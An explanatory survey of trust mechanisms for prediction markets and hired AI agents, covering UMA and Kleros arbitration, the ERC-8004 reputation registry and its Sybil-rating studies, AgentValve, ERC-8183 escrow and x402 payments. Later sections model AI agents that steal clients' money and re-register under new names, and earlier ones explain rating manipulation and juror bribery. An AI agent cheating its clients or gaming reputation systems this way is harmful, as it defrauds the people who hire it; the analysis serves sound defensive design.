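The next large dispute was over whether a sale counted if it was confirmed only after the deadline. In a market with more than $60 million in trading, traders bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by May 31, 2026. On June 1, Strategy disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31. Traders who had bet on Yes argued that the sale had met the deadline, while those who had bet on No argued that nobody could have confirmed it in time. That day, Polymarket added a note to the market saying that later confirmation did not count. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power then went to No.

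A vote that lopsided fits the theory of focal points, since the note gave every voter a good idea of what the others would choose. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) explains that Polymarket cannot override the vote, but in this case the vote agreed with its note. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that two traders sued on July 3 for breach of contract and deceptive practices. Under Polymarket's rules, a clarification may not change the basic intent of a question, and the complaint centers on whether this one did.

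Also in June 2026, a $345 million market on peace between the US and Iran went into dispute. The two countries had announced an interim agreement, but the market required a "permanent" end to hostilities. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that nine token holders had half the voting power. On December 6, 2026, EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reported another dispute, in which traders had challenged two proposed Yes answers to whether wallets attributed to Bitcoin's inventor had been active.

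The system around the vote has become more centralized. In July 2026, the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) audited new software that connects UMA to Polymarket. UMA's staff open each request for an answer, administrators can restrict who proposes, and only an authorized party can finalize a result. The software sets no limit on how long a market can stay unresolved. If the connection fails, a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can settle the market directly. OpenZeppelin assumed in its review that all these operators are honest and competent. Kalshi, a competitor regulated in the US, decides disputes itself.

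### Jurors drawn by lot

Kleros, another arbitration system on Ethereum, also pays people for agreeing with the majority, but it gives each case to a small jury instead of all token holders. *Accord*, which proposes a similar system for the Solana blockchain, describes how Kleros works. People stake Kleros's token to join a pool for a particular type of case, and the software draws jurors at random, with chances proportional to their stakes. The jurors cast sealed votes, and the most popular answer wins. Those who chose it receive the arbitration fees and the stakes of those who did not. A losing party can appeal to a new jury of twice the size plus one, so successive appeals go from 3 jurors to 7, 15 and then 31.

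Drawing jurors at random makes a large minority stake less useful to an attacker. Suppose an attacker has 25% of the stake and all other jurors vote honestly. The attacker has a 16% chance of getting a majority on a jury of 3, 7% on a jury of 7 and 1.7% on a jury of 15. If the attacker has more than half the stake, larger juries raise the chance of a majority instead. Kleros's last defense in that case is a fork, in which users split off a new version of the system.

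Random selection also makes private bribes harder if the jurors stay secret. *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (2022), a proposal for reversible transactions on Ethereum, would hide the judges' identities until all of them had voted, so a briber would not know whom to approach. A briber can get around this by publicly offering to pay jurors who vote a certain way, then paying them once the votes are revealed. Each appeal makes this offer more expensive because it has to cover a larger jury.

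*Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* notes that Kleros had reportedly settled more than a thousand disputes by 2022. In 2020, *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* found no study of Kleros's error rate and called the claim that its jurors converge on the truth a conjecture.

### Automated adjudicators

Some questions can be settled without a vote. For bets on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise or fall, Polymarket uses price data from another oracle, Chainlink, and compares the average price at the start and end of the period. Hyperliquid, a rival platform, has settled its prediction markets since May 2026 with automated newsfeed software run by its blockchain's validators. Each contract names its data source in advance, and traders have to trust that source and the validators. A newsfeed also cannot settle disputes over wording, such as what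 "permanent" means.

Language models can attempt such questions. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* contrasts fast, cheap automation, which handles only structured data and can fail on unusual cases, with slow, expensive human arbitration, which can handle ambiguity. Its plan for AI adjudicators draws on UMA's structure, in which cheap automation settles most questions and people decide the few that someone disputes. If a model were right 90% of the time, people would still have to catch about a hundred errors in every thousand answers during the challenge period. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026), a case study of Polymarket questions that UMA settled, warns that a few token holders could sway results if voting power is concentrated or few people take part. Although a language model has no bets of its own to protect,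 whoever chooses the model and writes its instructions may have bets on the outcome.

UMA already allows bots to propose, dispute and vote. A bot has the same incentive as a person to match the majority. If many voters consult the same model, its answer becomes the obvious one to coordinate on, and anyone who notices that the answer is wrong loses money by voting against it.

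## ERC-8004, a public reputation registry for AI agents

UMA and Kleros step in after two parties disagree, but an AI agent hiring a stranger would rather know beforehand how that stranger has treated other clients. On an ordinary marketplace, the company running the site keeps the reviews and can delete fake ones. ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard, puts the reviews on a blockchain that no single company controls. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) reports that people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025. It went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and by September was running on more than twenty networks.

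### Three registries and one rule

The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered digital token, which the owner can sell along with the agent's reputation. The token points to a file that describes the agent and lists the addresses where other programs can reach it.

Each rating in the Reputation Registry consists of the reviewer's blockchain address, a number, up to two tags describing what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with details such as a proof of payment. A reviewer can withdraw a rating, but it stays visible. Anyone can query the registry for an average over whichever reviewers and tags they choose, but there is no official score.

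The Validation Registry lets an agent ask a named validator to check its work on a job, and the validator records a result from 0 to 100. A validator might, for example, repeat the job and stand to lose a stake if it reports falsely. But Singh notes that this registry went back for rework, and the official deployment still lacked it in September 2026. Within the standard, clients therefore have only ratings to judge agents by.

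The contract accepts ratings of an agent from anyone except the agent's owner and operators the owner has authorized. Because the contract compares only addresses, the owner can send a few cents to a new address and post a rating from there.

Earlier drafts were stricter. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required clients to register too, and an agent had to authorize each client before that client could rate it. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site let clients rate without registering, but kept the authorization and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The deployed version has neither the authorization nor the score limit. One reason to drop the authorization is that an agent could use it to shut out clients it expected to complain. The authorization also didn't stop owners from promoting their own agents, because they could authorize fake clients. The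 later draft included the admission that "Sybil attacks are still possible".

### Registrations and ratings up to May 2026

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base up to May 13, 2026. The data include 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
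| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

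Most of the registered agents are little more than entries in the registry. On Ethereum, 53% had no file, and 446 batch transactions had created almost half of the total. On BSC, most agents had a valid file, but 49,187 registrations, nearly all of them on BSC, used the same stock description of a trading agent. The figures of 3%, 4% and 15% are for agents whose files declare at least one service endpoint, an address where a program can reach the service. Xiong and colleagues call these endpoints live but don't describe testing whether they respond, so the share of working agents may be even lower.

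Mass registration isn't necessarily misconduct. The platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses, presumably those of its users.

Registrations have kept growing since. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 identities by October 2026, though this figure is not limited to the same three networks. Use of the ratings has lagged. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (OB-David) counted about 34,000 agents on Ethereum by June 9. Of these, 95% had never received a rating, and agents seldom rated one another. Agents may also deal with each other without leaving any trace on a blockchain, so these counts are a better measure of the registry's use than of how much business agents do.

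### Four conditions for a usable score

The registry met none of the four conditions that Xiong and colleagues say must hold before a client can rely on an agent's average rating.

**Ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale for their average to be meaningful.** The registry accepts almost any number. Of the Ethereum ratings tagged "review", half are 4 or lower and a quarter are 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers score out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, 732 records report an agent's revenue, with a mean of about 1,640. An agent with ratings of 80 and 90 and a revenue record of 1,640 would have an average of 603. Filtering by tag doesn't solve this, because reviewers use the same tag in different ways. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose a separate score for each kind of task, weighted by how rigorously the work was checked. They have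 not tested the idea, and they leave open how to handle collusion and newcomers.

**A few dishonest ratings must not decide the score.** If an agent has $n$ ratings with an average of $m$, a single new rating of

$$(n+1)\tau - nm$$

moves the average to any target $\tau$. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have brought it down to zero, and the contract would have accepted it.

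The earlier limit of 0 to 100 would have prevented that attack, and some services apply a similar limit. QuickNode (2026), whose website lets people browse the registries, excludes values outside that range from its averages. But most agents have so few ratings that even ratings within the range can inflate their averages. An agent with two ratings averaging 85 reaches 90 with one more rating of 100. Among ratings that use a 0–100 scale, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each network needed one top rating to reach 90, and that 68–88% needed five or fewer.

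**Each rating must reflect a real interaction.** The contract doesn't require evidence of one, and almost no reviewers provide any. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent a payment of the kind used by x402, a protocol through which agents pay for online services. The others may still have dealt with the agents they rated, by using a free service or paying in some other way, but a client has no way to confirm this.

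**Manipulating a score must cost more than it can earn.** One rating is usually enough to manipulate a score, so manipulation typically costs as much as posting one rating. On Base, the agents whose income Xiong and colleagues could trace had received a median of $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating. Past income is only a rough guide to what an attacker could gain, but the gap is so large that a better estimate would hardly change the conclusion that manipulation costs too little.

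The standard's designers did not intend clients to rely on the raw average. The contract requires the caller to name the reviewers to include, and the designers expected other services to emerge that would rate the reviewers. Singh defends ERC-8004 as a shared public record and advises clients to count only reviewers they know or those who can prove they paid. That is sound advice, but a client that already knows trustworthy reviewers has less need of a public registry. According to Xiong and colleagues, the services that would rate reviewers for other clients do not yet exist.

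### How the study flagged Sybils

A new blockchain address usually can't post a rating until someone sends it coins to pay the fee. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first coins and flagged reviewers as Sybils if those coins came from the same address, directly or through another reviewer.

Some of the groups are hard to explain as honest reviewing. On BSC, one address funded 20 reviewers, who posted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents. That is about three quarters of all ratings on the network, and 73% of them were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 addresses through a contract. Each address gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction.

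Some individual ratings also have comments that don't describe the agent being rated. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a February 5 rating on Base that gives an agent 100 for "privacy", with the comment "Audited implementations of ERC-8004 lead to higher confidence in deployments." QuickNode's record of a rating the next day, for a different agent on Ethereum, shows the same score, tag and comment.

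However, a shared funder does not prove that one person controls the reviewers. Customers who withdraw coins from the same exchange can share a funder, as can users of an app that pays their first fees. Xiong and colleagues do not mention excluding exchanges, so the flagged share may be too high. The rule may also miss some Sybils, because an owner can fund each address from a different source. It also excludes contracts as funders, so it would not have linked the 80 addresses on Base through the contract that funded them.

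The method also doesn't show what the reviewers were trying to achieve. On Ethereum, the pattern looks like promotion. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents with a valid file and a service. Removing the flagged ratings lowered the scores of those agents that also had other ratings by a median of 15.9 points. On BSC, removing flagged ratings raised the scores of agents that had other ratings by a median of 9.1 points. On Base, the median hardly changed. Reviewers there had also rated 11,800 agents that had no link to any file and so could hardly have been attracting clients. Much of the activity on BSC and Base looks like software working through a list, perhaps to make the registry seem busy or to collect some reward.

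Without the flagged reviewers, 24,822 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base would have no ratings left. This loss matters more to a client than the changes in other agents' scores. Even if a large share of the flagged reviewers were genuine, a cautious client would have few ratings to rely on.

Reviews with a declared payment proof are no more trustworthy than those without one. On Base, 92.6% of the 770 such reviews came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for reviews with no evidence. The proof is an entry in a file, and the contract does not check it.

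### Why better averages are not enough

Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for each tag, a median in place of the mean, a limit on each reviewer's influence, verified payments, and a stake that reviewers lose if someone successfully disputes their rating. These changes would make manipulation harder, but most of them still depend on counting identities. An attacker with more identities than there are honest reviewers also controls the median. A verified payment is weak evidence if the attacker owns both the reviewer and the agent, because the attacker gets the money back, minus fees.

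*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed addition to the standard, would combine an agent's ratings across networks and permanently deduct points for misconduct. Someone would need the power to deduct points, and an agent with a ruined score could register again as a newcomer. TAP would also give a bonus to agents rated on several networks, which an attacker could earn by posting a few fake ratings on each.

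Douceur argued, before blockchains existed, that Sybil identities are always possible without a central authority. His argument also covers vouching, where a system accepts a newcomer once enough existing members support it. An attacker who controls that many members can admit as many more as it likes. A good review is a form of vouching, and in an open registry the attacker can add identities without any existing member's support. A laboratory game avoids this problem because the experimenter decides who the players are.

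In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved more generally that no symmetric reputation function can be Sybil-proof unless it gives everyone the same score. A reputation function turns a record of who rated whom into a score for each participant. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, so that no participant gets special treatment.

The proof works by copying the whole network. Suppose Ann's agent ranks above Ben's. Ben creates a fake copy of every participant, including Ann's agent, and has the copies rate one another as the originals did. Any symmetric function scores participants only by the pattern of ratings, so it must give the copy of Ann's agent the same score as the original. Ben now controls an identity that ranks level with Ann's agent.

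On Base, reposting all 122,798 ratings at the median cost of $0.0027 each would cost about $330, plus the cost of registering the copies. Adding more data, such as who funded each reviewer, would make the attack more expensive, but the attacker would have only one more pattern to copy.

A registry can get around the theorem either by making copying expensive, as stakes do, or by giving up symmetry and treating some participants as special from the start.

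### EigenTrust and its pre-trusted peers

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives up symmetry. Each participant divides its trust among the others according to how well past downloads from them went. If $c_{ij}$ is the share that participant $i$ gives to participant $j$, then $j$'s overall score is

$$t_j = (1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i + a\,p_j.$$

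A good opinion therefore counts for more if it comes from someone with a high score. The last term breaks the symmetry by returning a fraction $a$ of all trust, in every round of the calculation, to a few pre-trusted participants, such as the network's founders. For everyone else, $p_j$ is zero. If nobody in the original network trusts anyone in a copy of it, no trust flows into the copy and its members score zero.

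An attacker can still raise its score by passing the trust it receives among its own identities. Suppose $a$ is 0.2 and honest participants direct 1% of the network's trust to the attacker's identities in each round. If those identities pass all their trust to one another, their combined score $T$ satisfies $T = 0.8(0.01 + T)$, which gives 4%, compared with 0.8% if they passed it all back to honest participants. The total is 4% whether the attacker has two identities or 10,000.

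The drawback is that everyone must accept the choice of pre-trusted participants. If an attacker controls one of them, trust flows to the attacker in every round. EigenTrust also produces only a relative score, so a client must still decide how much money to risk on an agent with, say, 4% of the trust.

### AgentValve and limits on losses

AgentValve, the protocol that Zhang, Luo and Kate published in October 2026, replaces the score with an amount of money. It limits the total that honest agents can have at risk with all of an attacker's identities combined, without trying to detect which identities are fake. The idea comes from Bazaar, an earlier design for limiting fraud on centralized marketplaces.

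Each agent extends a certain amount of trust, called capacity, to agents it has dealt with. Suppose Ann's agent extends 10 to Ben's, and Ben's extends 8 to a translation agent that Ann has never used. Ann wants to pay the translator 5:

1. Software outside the blockchain looks for a chain of trust from Ann to the translator. Anyone can run this software, and nobody has to trust it, because the contract checks the result.
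2. The contract reserves 5 on each link, which leaves 5 free between Ann and Ben and 3 between Ben and the translator. The money itself goes straight to the translator.
3. If Ann reports good service, the reserved capacity becomes free again, and she gains a direct link of 5 to the translator for next time. If she gives neutral feedback or none before the deadline, the capacity becomes free but there is no new link. If she reports bad service, the contract permanently removes 5 from both links.

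The translator's owner can create 10,000 more identities and have them extend huge amounts of trust to one another. But every chain from an honest agent to any of them must include a link that an honest agent extended to one of the owner's identities. In this example, the only such link is Ben's, so honest agents can never have more than 8 at risk with the whole group at one time. More generally, Zhang and colleagues prove that the amount at risk never exceeds the total capacity that honest agents extend to the attacker's identities. The proof depends on reserving capacity, because otherwise several clients could rely on the same 8 at once.

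Newcomers start without links, so AgentValve relies on pre-trusted agents called TrustRoots, as EigenTrust relies on pre-trusted participants. A new seller pays a nonrefundable fee and receives the same amount of capacity from a TrustRoot, up to a budget. An attacker who pays 100 for 100 of capacity and then steals 100 gains nothing, and splitting the fee among many identities does not help. A new buyer can make a first purchase through a TrustRoot from a seller that already has capacity with that TrustRoot.

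Dishonest buyers can also destroy the capacity that honest agents need to trade with one another, by complaining about good service. To do so, they need links into the honest part of the network, which they can create only by paying honest sellers. Zhang and colleagues prove that if chains can have at most $H$ links, dishonest buyers can destroy at most $H - 1$ dollars of capacity between honest agents for each dollar they pay honest sellers. With a limit of six links, that is five dollars. The cost to the attacker may be lower, because a seller might refund the payment while the capacity it created remains.

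### AgentValve's tests and assumptions

Zhang and colleagues built a prototype and tested it on a private copy of the Ethereum software. They built the trust network from Ethereum transfers made between January 29 and August 2, 2026, which gave them 1,055 agents and 1,628 links. They picked five parts of this network, treated each as an attacker's territory, and added up to 10,000 fake identities. The amount at risk stayed at the limit, but it grew 10,000-fold under two simpler policies that based spending limits on the number or value of good reviews. That growth is unsurprising, since the simpler policies let every new identity add the same amount again. The test shows that the prototype enforces the limit, but not how real attackers would respond.

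The tests of ordinary payments are more informative because they show how often the protection blocks honest users' payments. Of 100 sample payments on the Ethereum network, 44 could not go through by any combination of chains because the links were too few or too small. AgentValve accepted only 50, even with up to eight chains of ten links each. Zhang and colleagues expect the acceptance rate to improve as the market grows. The same settings let every payment through on an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six links each. But that network's links were spread evenly, and a real market with a few popular agents and many isolated ones might do worse.

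A payment over a single direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in fees on Ethereum. At the same prices, a payment split over eight separate paths of eight links each would cost about $0.67 to $3.36. Either fee would be high for small jobs, although fees are lower on networks such as Base.

The guarantee assumes that the blockchain is secure and the TrustRoots are honest. Somebody has to choose the TrustRoots and set their budgets, so part of a central authority's role remains. Honest clients also have to report bad service before the deadline. If a client can't tell that a translation is wrong, or notices too late, the capacity becomes free again and the seller can cheat the next client.

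The limit also covers only the amount at risk at any one moment, not past losses. Because it rises as a seller collects good feedback, AgentValve does not stop an owner from earning a reputation honestly and then using it to cheat. A malicious buyer can also tie up a seller's capacity by repeatedly paying and withholding feedback until the deadline. Zhang and colleagues suggest that shorter chains and limits on simultaneous requests might reduce this problem, but they leave it to future work.

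## Escrow and stakes for hired AI agents

AgentValve limits how much a stranger's agent can steal, but the client still has to pay first and complain about bad work afterwards. With escrow, a smart contract instead locks the payment and releases it only after someone has judged the work. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft Ethereum standard, proposes a basic version for agents that hire one another.

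### One job under ERC-8183

Suppose Ann's agent wants to pay a translation agent 5 for translating a document:

1. Ann's agent creates a job on the contract. It names the translator, a deadline and an evaluator, the address that will judge the work.
2. The two agents agree on the price, and Ann's agent transfers 5 to the contract. From then on, Ann can't simply take the money back.
3. The translator delivers the document outside the blockchain and submits a reference to it, such as a hash.
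4. The evaluator accepts or rejects the work. If it accepts, the contract pays the translator, minus any fees. If it rejects, Ann gets her 5 back.
5. If the deadline passes without a verdict, anyone can trigger a refund to Ann.

The translator can no longer take the money and disappear, and Ann can no longer cancel halfway through. But both now depend on the evaluator. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can accept or reject work arbitrarily, and the draft provides no appeal.

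The draft allows Ann's own agent to be the evaluator. The agent could read the translation and keep both the text and the money, either by rejecting the work or by staying silent until the deadline.

An independent evaluator may instead be biased toward accepting work. In the sample code published with the draft, the contract can pay the evaluator a percentage of the price, but only if the evaluator accepts the work, so one interested only in fees would accept everything. One proposal in the standard's online discussion thread, *ERC-8183*, would require evaluators to post a stake and assign them to jobs at random so that a client cannot pick an accomplice. Someone would still have to decide which verdicts were bad enough for an evaluator to lose its stake.

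The sample code adds another trusted party, an administrator who can replace the contract's program and change the fees while Ann's money is locked up. The draft also requires Ann's agent to state the expected price when it pays, so that the translator cannot raise the price at the last moment, but the sample code doesn't check the stated price. Ann's agent would have to protect itself by limiting how much the contract may withdraw from its account.

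Even a correct contract protects only the money it holds. Suppose Ann hires an agent to convert 100 in one currency into another for a fee of 1. The draft describes an add-on for such jobs that passes the 100 to the agent as soon as Ann has funded the job. The agent must deposit the converted money before it can submit the work. But if the agent never submits anything, it still has the 100 and Ann gets back only her fee, so escrowing the fee does little to stop theft in such a job.

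### x402 payments

Several blockchain transactions and an evaluator would be too much trouble for a purchase of a few cents. Agents make such purchases through x402, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It is named after HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", which websites hardly ever used.

An agent requests some data, and the server replies with code 402 and a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorization to pay. A third party called a facilitator checks the authorization, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The payment is usually in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar.

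The facilitator can't redirect the money, because the buyer's signature covers the recipient. But x402 has no escrow and no evaluator. If the data is useless, the buyer loses the price of one request and can only switch sellers. That is tolerable for a weather report but not for the currency conversion. x402 can also work with ERC-8183, which recommends an extension that lets a facilitator submit an agent's signed instructions to the escrow contract.

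### What the payment counts include

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics company. By the third quarter of 2026, Base had recorded more than 138 million x402 payments, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents.

These are counts of payments, not of agents buying things from strangers. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base between September 17, 2025 and June 23, 2026, worth $44.1 million in total. They traced where the money came from and where it went:

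- In 21.2% of the payments, the payer and recipient were the same wallet, or belonged to a group of wallets among which all the money circulated. Ling and colleagues call these payments fictitious. They made up 54% of the total value.
- In another 63.8%, the two wallets were linked, for example because an unusual source had funded both. Some of these may be a company's transfers between wallets it manages for customers.
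- In the remaining 15%, the study found no link.

At most $20.3 million therefore could not be proven fictitious, including payments between linked wallets. Only $187,861 can be shown to have reached a service listed in Coinbase's catalog. The catalog's 25,163 listings on Base led to just 811 recipients, only 249 of which had ever earned at least $10.

Inflating the count is easy because the facilitators pay the network fees. Someone who wants a service to look popular can pay themselves repeatedly and get the money back. Ling and colleagues estimate that all 136.7 million payments cost the facilitators about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each. The Chainalysis total is so close to 136.7 million that it probably includes much of the same traffic.

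Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for TRM Labs, tried to estimate how much of the money sent through x402 came from AI agents. Since May 2025, $52.7 million had moved through x402 on Base, Solana and Polygon. About half remained after Hodge removed self-payments, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that remainder, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents.

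That estimate depends heavily on Hodge's assumption that varied prices are a sign of an AI agent. Hodge used prices because a blockchain records the same thing whether the payer is an agent or a simple script. An agent that keeps buying from one service at a fixed price would count as a script, so the true share could be higher. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted volume of $15.0 million for 109.6 million x402 transactions.

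Chainalysis also found signs of regular use. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, and about 90% of active wallets that met its criteria received another deposit within 30 days. These patterns could come from developers who rely on agents for everyday work, or from an operator whose script keeps refilling wallets to pay itself.

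### Cheap pseudonyms

A seller that wants repeat business has a reason to deliver good work even without escrow. The main doubt about reputation so far has been that owners can fake ratings, as many appear to have done on ERC-8004. But even if every rating is genuine, an agent with an excellent record can still cheat its clients and come back under a new name.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analyzed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, participants repeatedly meet at random and can change their names for free. A cheater with a new name looks exactly like an honest newcomer, so cheating has no consequences if everyone treats newcomers well. Cooperation can survive if established participants treat newcomers badly at first, but then honest newcomers suffer too. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes,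 no other arrangement can achieve much more cooperation.

They also consider an entry fee, like the one new sellers pay under AgentValve. Clients could then trust newcomers, but the fee would keep out honest participants who expect to earn little. Another option is to give each person one free pseudonym that they can never replace. People could stay anonymous to their trading partners, but someone would have to make sure nobody obtained a second pseudonym.

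### When a good reputation is worth stealing from

In Friedman and Resnick's model, a good reputation protects its owner from bad treatment. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) adds that clients entrust more money to an agent with a good reputation. A better reputation therefore raises the agent's future income, but also the amount it can steal today.

In their model, an agent decides in each period whether to work honestly or to steal and start again from a worse position. Looking only at the current period, cheating pays if

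$$[\theta - f - \kappa^S(1-a)]\,v - \kappa^R > 0.$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $v$ is the value of the business the agent handles in the period. It rises with the agent's score and with the length of its record.
- $\theta$ is the share of that value the agent could steal.
- $f$ is the fee it earns for honest work, as a share of $v$.
- $\kappa^S$ is the stake it must post, also as a share of $v$. It loses the stake if it cheats.
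- $a$ is the cost of locking up one unit of stake for one period, such as the interest it could have earned elsewhere.
- $\kappa^R$ is the fixed cost of getting back into business after cheating.

An agent that cheats gains $\theta v$ but loses its stake, $\kappa^S v$, and pays the restart cost, $\kappa^R$. An agent that works honestly earns $fv$ minus the cost of locking up the stake, $a\kappa^S v$. The left side of the condition is the difference between these two net payoffs.

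Suppose an agent handles $v = 1$, could steal half of it ($\theta = 0.5$), and earns a fee of 5% ($f = 0.05$). Locking up the stake costs 2% per period ($a = 0.02$), and restarting costs 0.1. Without a stake, cheating yields 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, compared with 0.05 for honest work. To remove the temptation, the stake must satisfy

$$\kappa^S \geq \frac{0.5 - 0.05 - 0.1}{1 - 0.02} \approx 0.357,$$

or about 36% of the value handled. At that point, cheating and honesty both yield about 0.043.

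The condition leaves out the cost of doing the work, which an agent avoids by cheating. If honest work costs the agent 0.03, cheating is still profitable with a 36% stake, and the stake has to be about 39%. The required share also depends on the size of the business. If the agent handles 10 instead of 1, the restart cost hardly matters and the stake must be about 45%, again ignoring the cost of the work. If it handles only 0.2, the restart cost alone is enough to deter cheating.

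### What future income changes

An honest agent also keeps its future business. Gatta and colleagues use a discount factor, $\beta$, for how much the agent values a payment in the next period relative to the same payment now. $\beta$ is closer to 1 for agents whose clients arrive more often. The full model must be solved by computer, but it becomes simple when reputation changes so slowly that an agent's volume stays practically constant under each name.

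Suppose the same agent has no stake, $\beta$ is 0.95, and a new name attracts a volume of only 0.1. Fees of 0.05 per period are worth 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1 in total. Cheating brings in 0.4 now and about 0.1 from honest work under the new name. The agent therefore stays honest, although under the one-period condition it would need a stake of 36%.

If $\beta$ is 0.85, honesty is worth 0.33 and cheating is worth 0.43, so a stake of about 11% is enough to keep the agent honest.

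In this second case, a better reputation makes the agent less trustworthy, so a client who picks the agent with the longest record may be picking the one with the most to gain from disappearing. Without a stake, an agent does better by cheating only if it handles more than about 0.43 per period. Gatta and colleagues show that temptation grows with reputation whenever $\theta$ is greater than $f/(1-\beta)$, that is, whenever the agent can steal more from each unit of business than it would ever earn in fees on it.

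Future income also fails to deter theft if a new name quickly attracts business. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.95 again, but a new name immediately attracts a volume of 0.6. The agent can then cheat in every period, stealing 0.3 each time and spending 0.1 to start again under a new name. Including the first theft, cheating is worth 4.2, compared with 1 for staying honest.

### What a stake costs honest agents

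A stake can deter cheating that reputation does not, but honest agents have to post it too. In the example, a stake of 36% costs an honest agent about 0.007 per period, or a seventh of its fee income. An agent that wanted to handle $1,000 for a client would need to lock up $360. Like an entry fee, the requirement favors owners who already have money.

A larger stake may also reduce the quality of the work. Gatta and colleagues prove that agents that never cheat put in the same effort or less when the stake is larger, because each additional client is worth less to them. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating, and suggest paying interest on it or accepting assets that have few other uses.

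Choosing that stake requires numbers that nobody has measured for real agents. The share an agent could steal differs greatly between jobs. A translator paid from escrow can steal very little, while an agent that converts currency could take everything it receives. Setting deposits in sealed-bid auctions poses a similar problem, because the right amount depends on how bidders' values are distributed.

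The calculation also assumes that an agent always loses its stake when it cheats. If clients detected only half of all cheating, the one-period stake in the example would have to rise from 36% to about 73%. No stake would be large enough if clients never detected cheating.

### Ways to check the work

Someone has to judge the quality of a translation, a design or a research report. ERC-8183's evaluator, which can be a person, a company or another AI agent, is meant to do this. The evaluator must be competent as well as honest, since a translation can read well and still be wrong. Judging long documents takes time, which makes the method expensive for small jobs. A client could instead ask token holders to vote, as UMA does, but UMA's voters have their own conflicts of interest.

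If a task has a single correct answer, the client can have a second agent repeat it and compare the results. Parkes and Shneidman used the same idea in their redundancy principle. Comparison works well for sorting a database or running a fixed set of tests on a program, but less well for text from a language model. The same request can produce different wording each time, so a difference doesn't prove that either answer is wrong. Two agents with the same owner could also agree on a false answer.

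Repeating every job to check it doubles the cost, so a client can repeat a random sample instead. Suppose an agent saves 10 cents by skipping a calculation and the client repeats one job in 20. The agent then needs to have more than $2 at stake, because it will lose the stake once in every 20 attempts on average. Checking fewer jobs saves the client money but requires honest agents to lock up larger stakes.

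A cryptographic proof can show that a given program produced a given result, without anyone rerunning the program. With a zero-knowledge proof, the agent can also keep its data private. Under ERC-8183, a smart contract that checks such proofs can serve as the evaluator, so nobody has to trust a person's verdict. But producing a proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself, so proofs suit short, exactly specified calculations with a lot of money at stake, such as working out how much each party to a contract is owed. Proofs also can't show that the client asked for the right calculation. For example, a proof can show that a particular model wrote a translation, but not that the translation is good.

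Trusted hardware is much faster than proofs. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. This method suits large models, for which proofs would be too slow, and confidential data, which repeated execution would expose to a second agent. Like a proof, an attestation shows which program ran, but not whether its output is good.

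The client has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. In 2025, several research groups showed that inexpensive equipment attached between a server's processor and its memory could defeat the protection. In some of these attacks, they extracted the secret keys used to sign attestations, which would let an attacker forge attestations. The attacks require physical access to the machine, so they are less of a worry in a well-guarded data center run by an independent company. But the client needs protection from the hired agent's owner, who may also own the computer it runs on.

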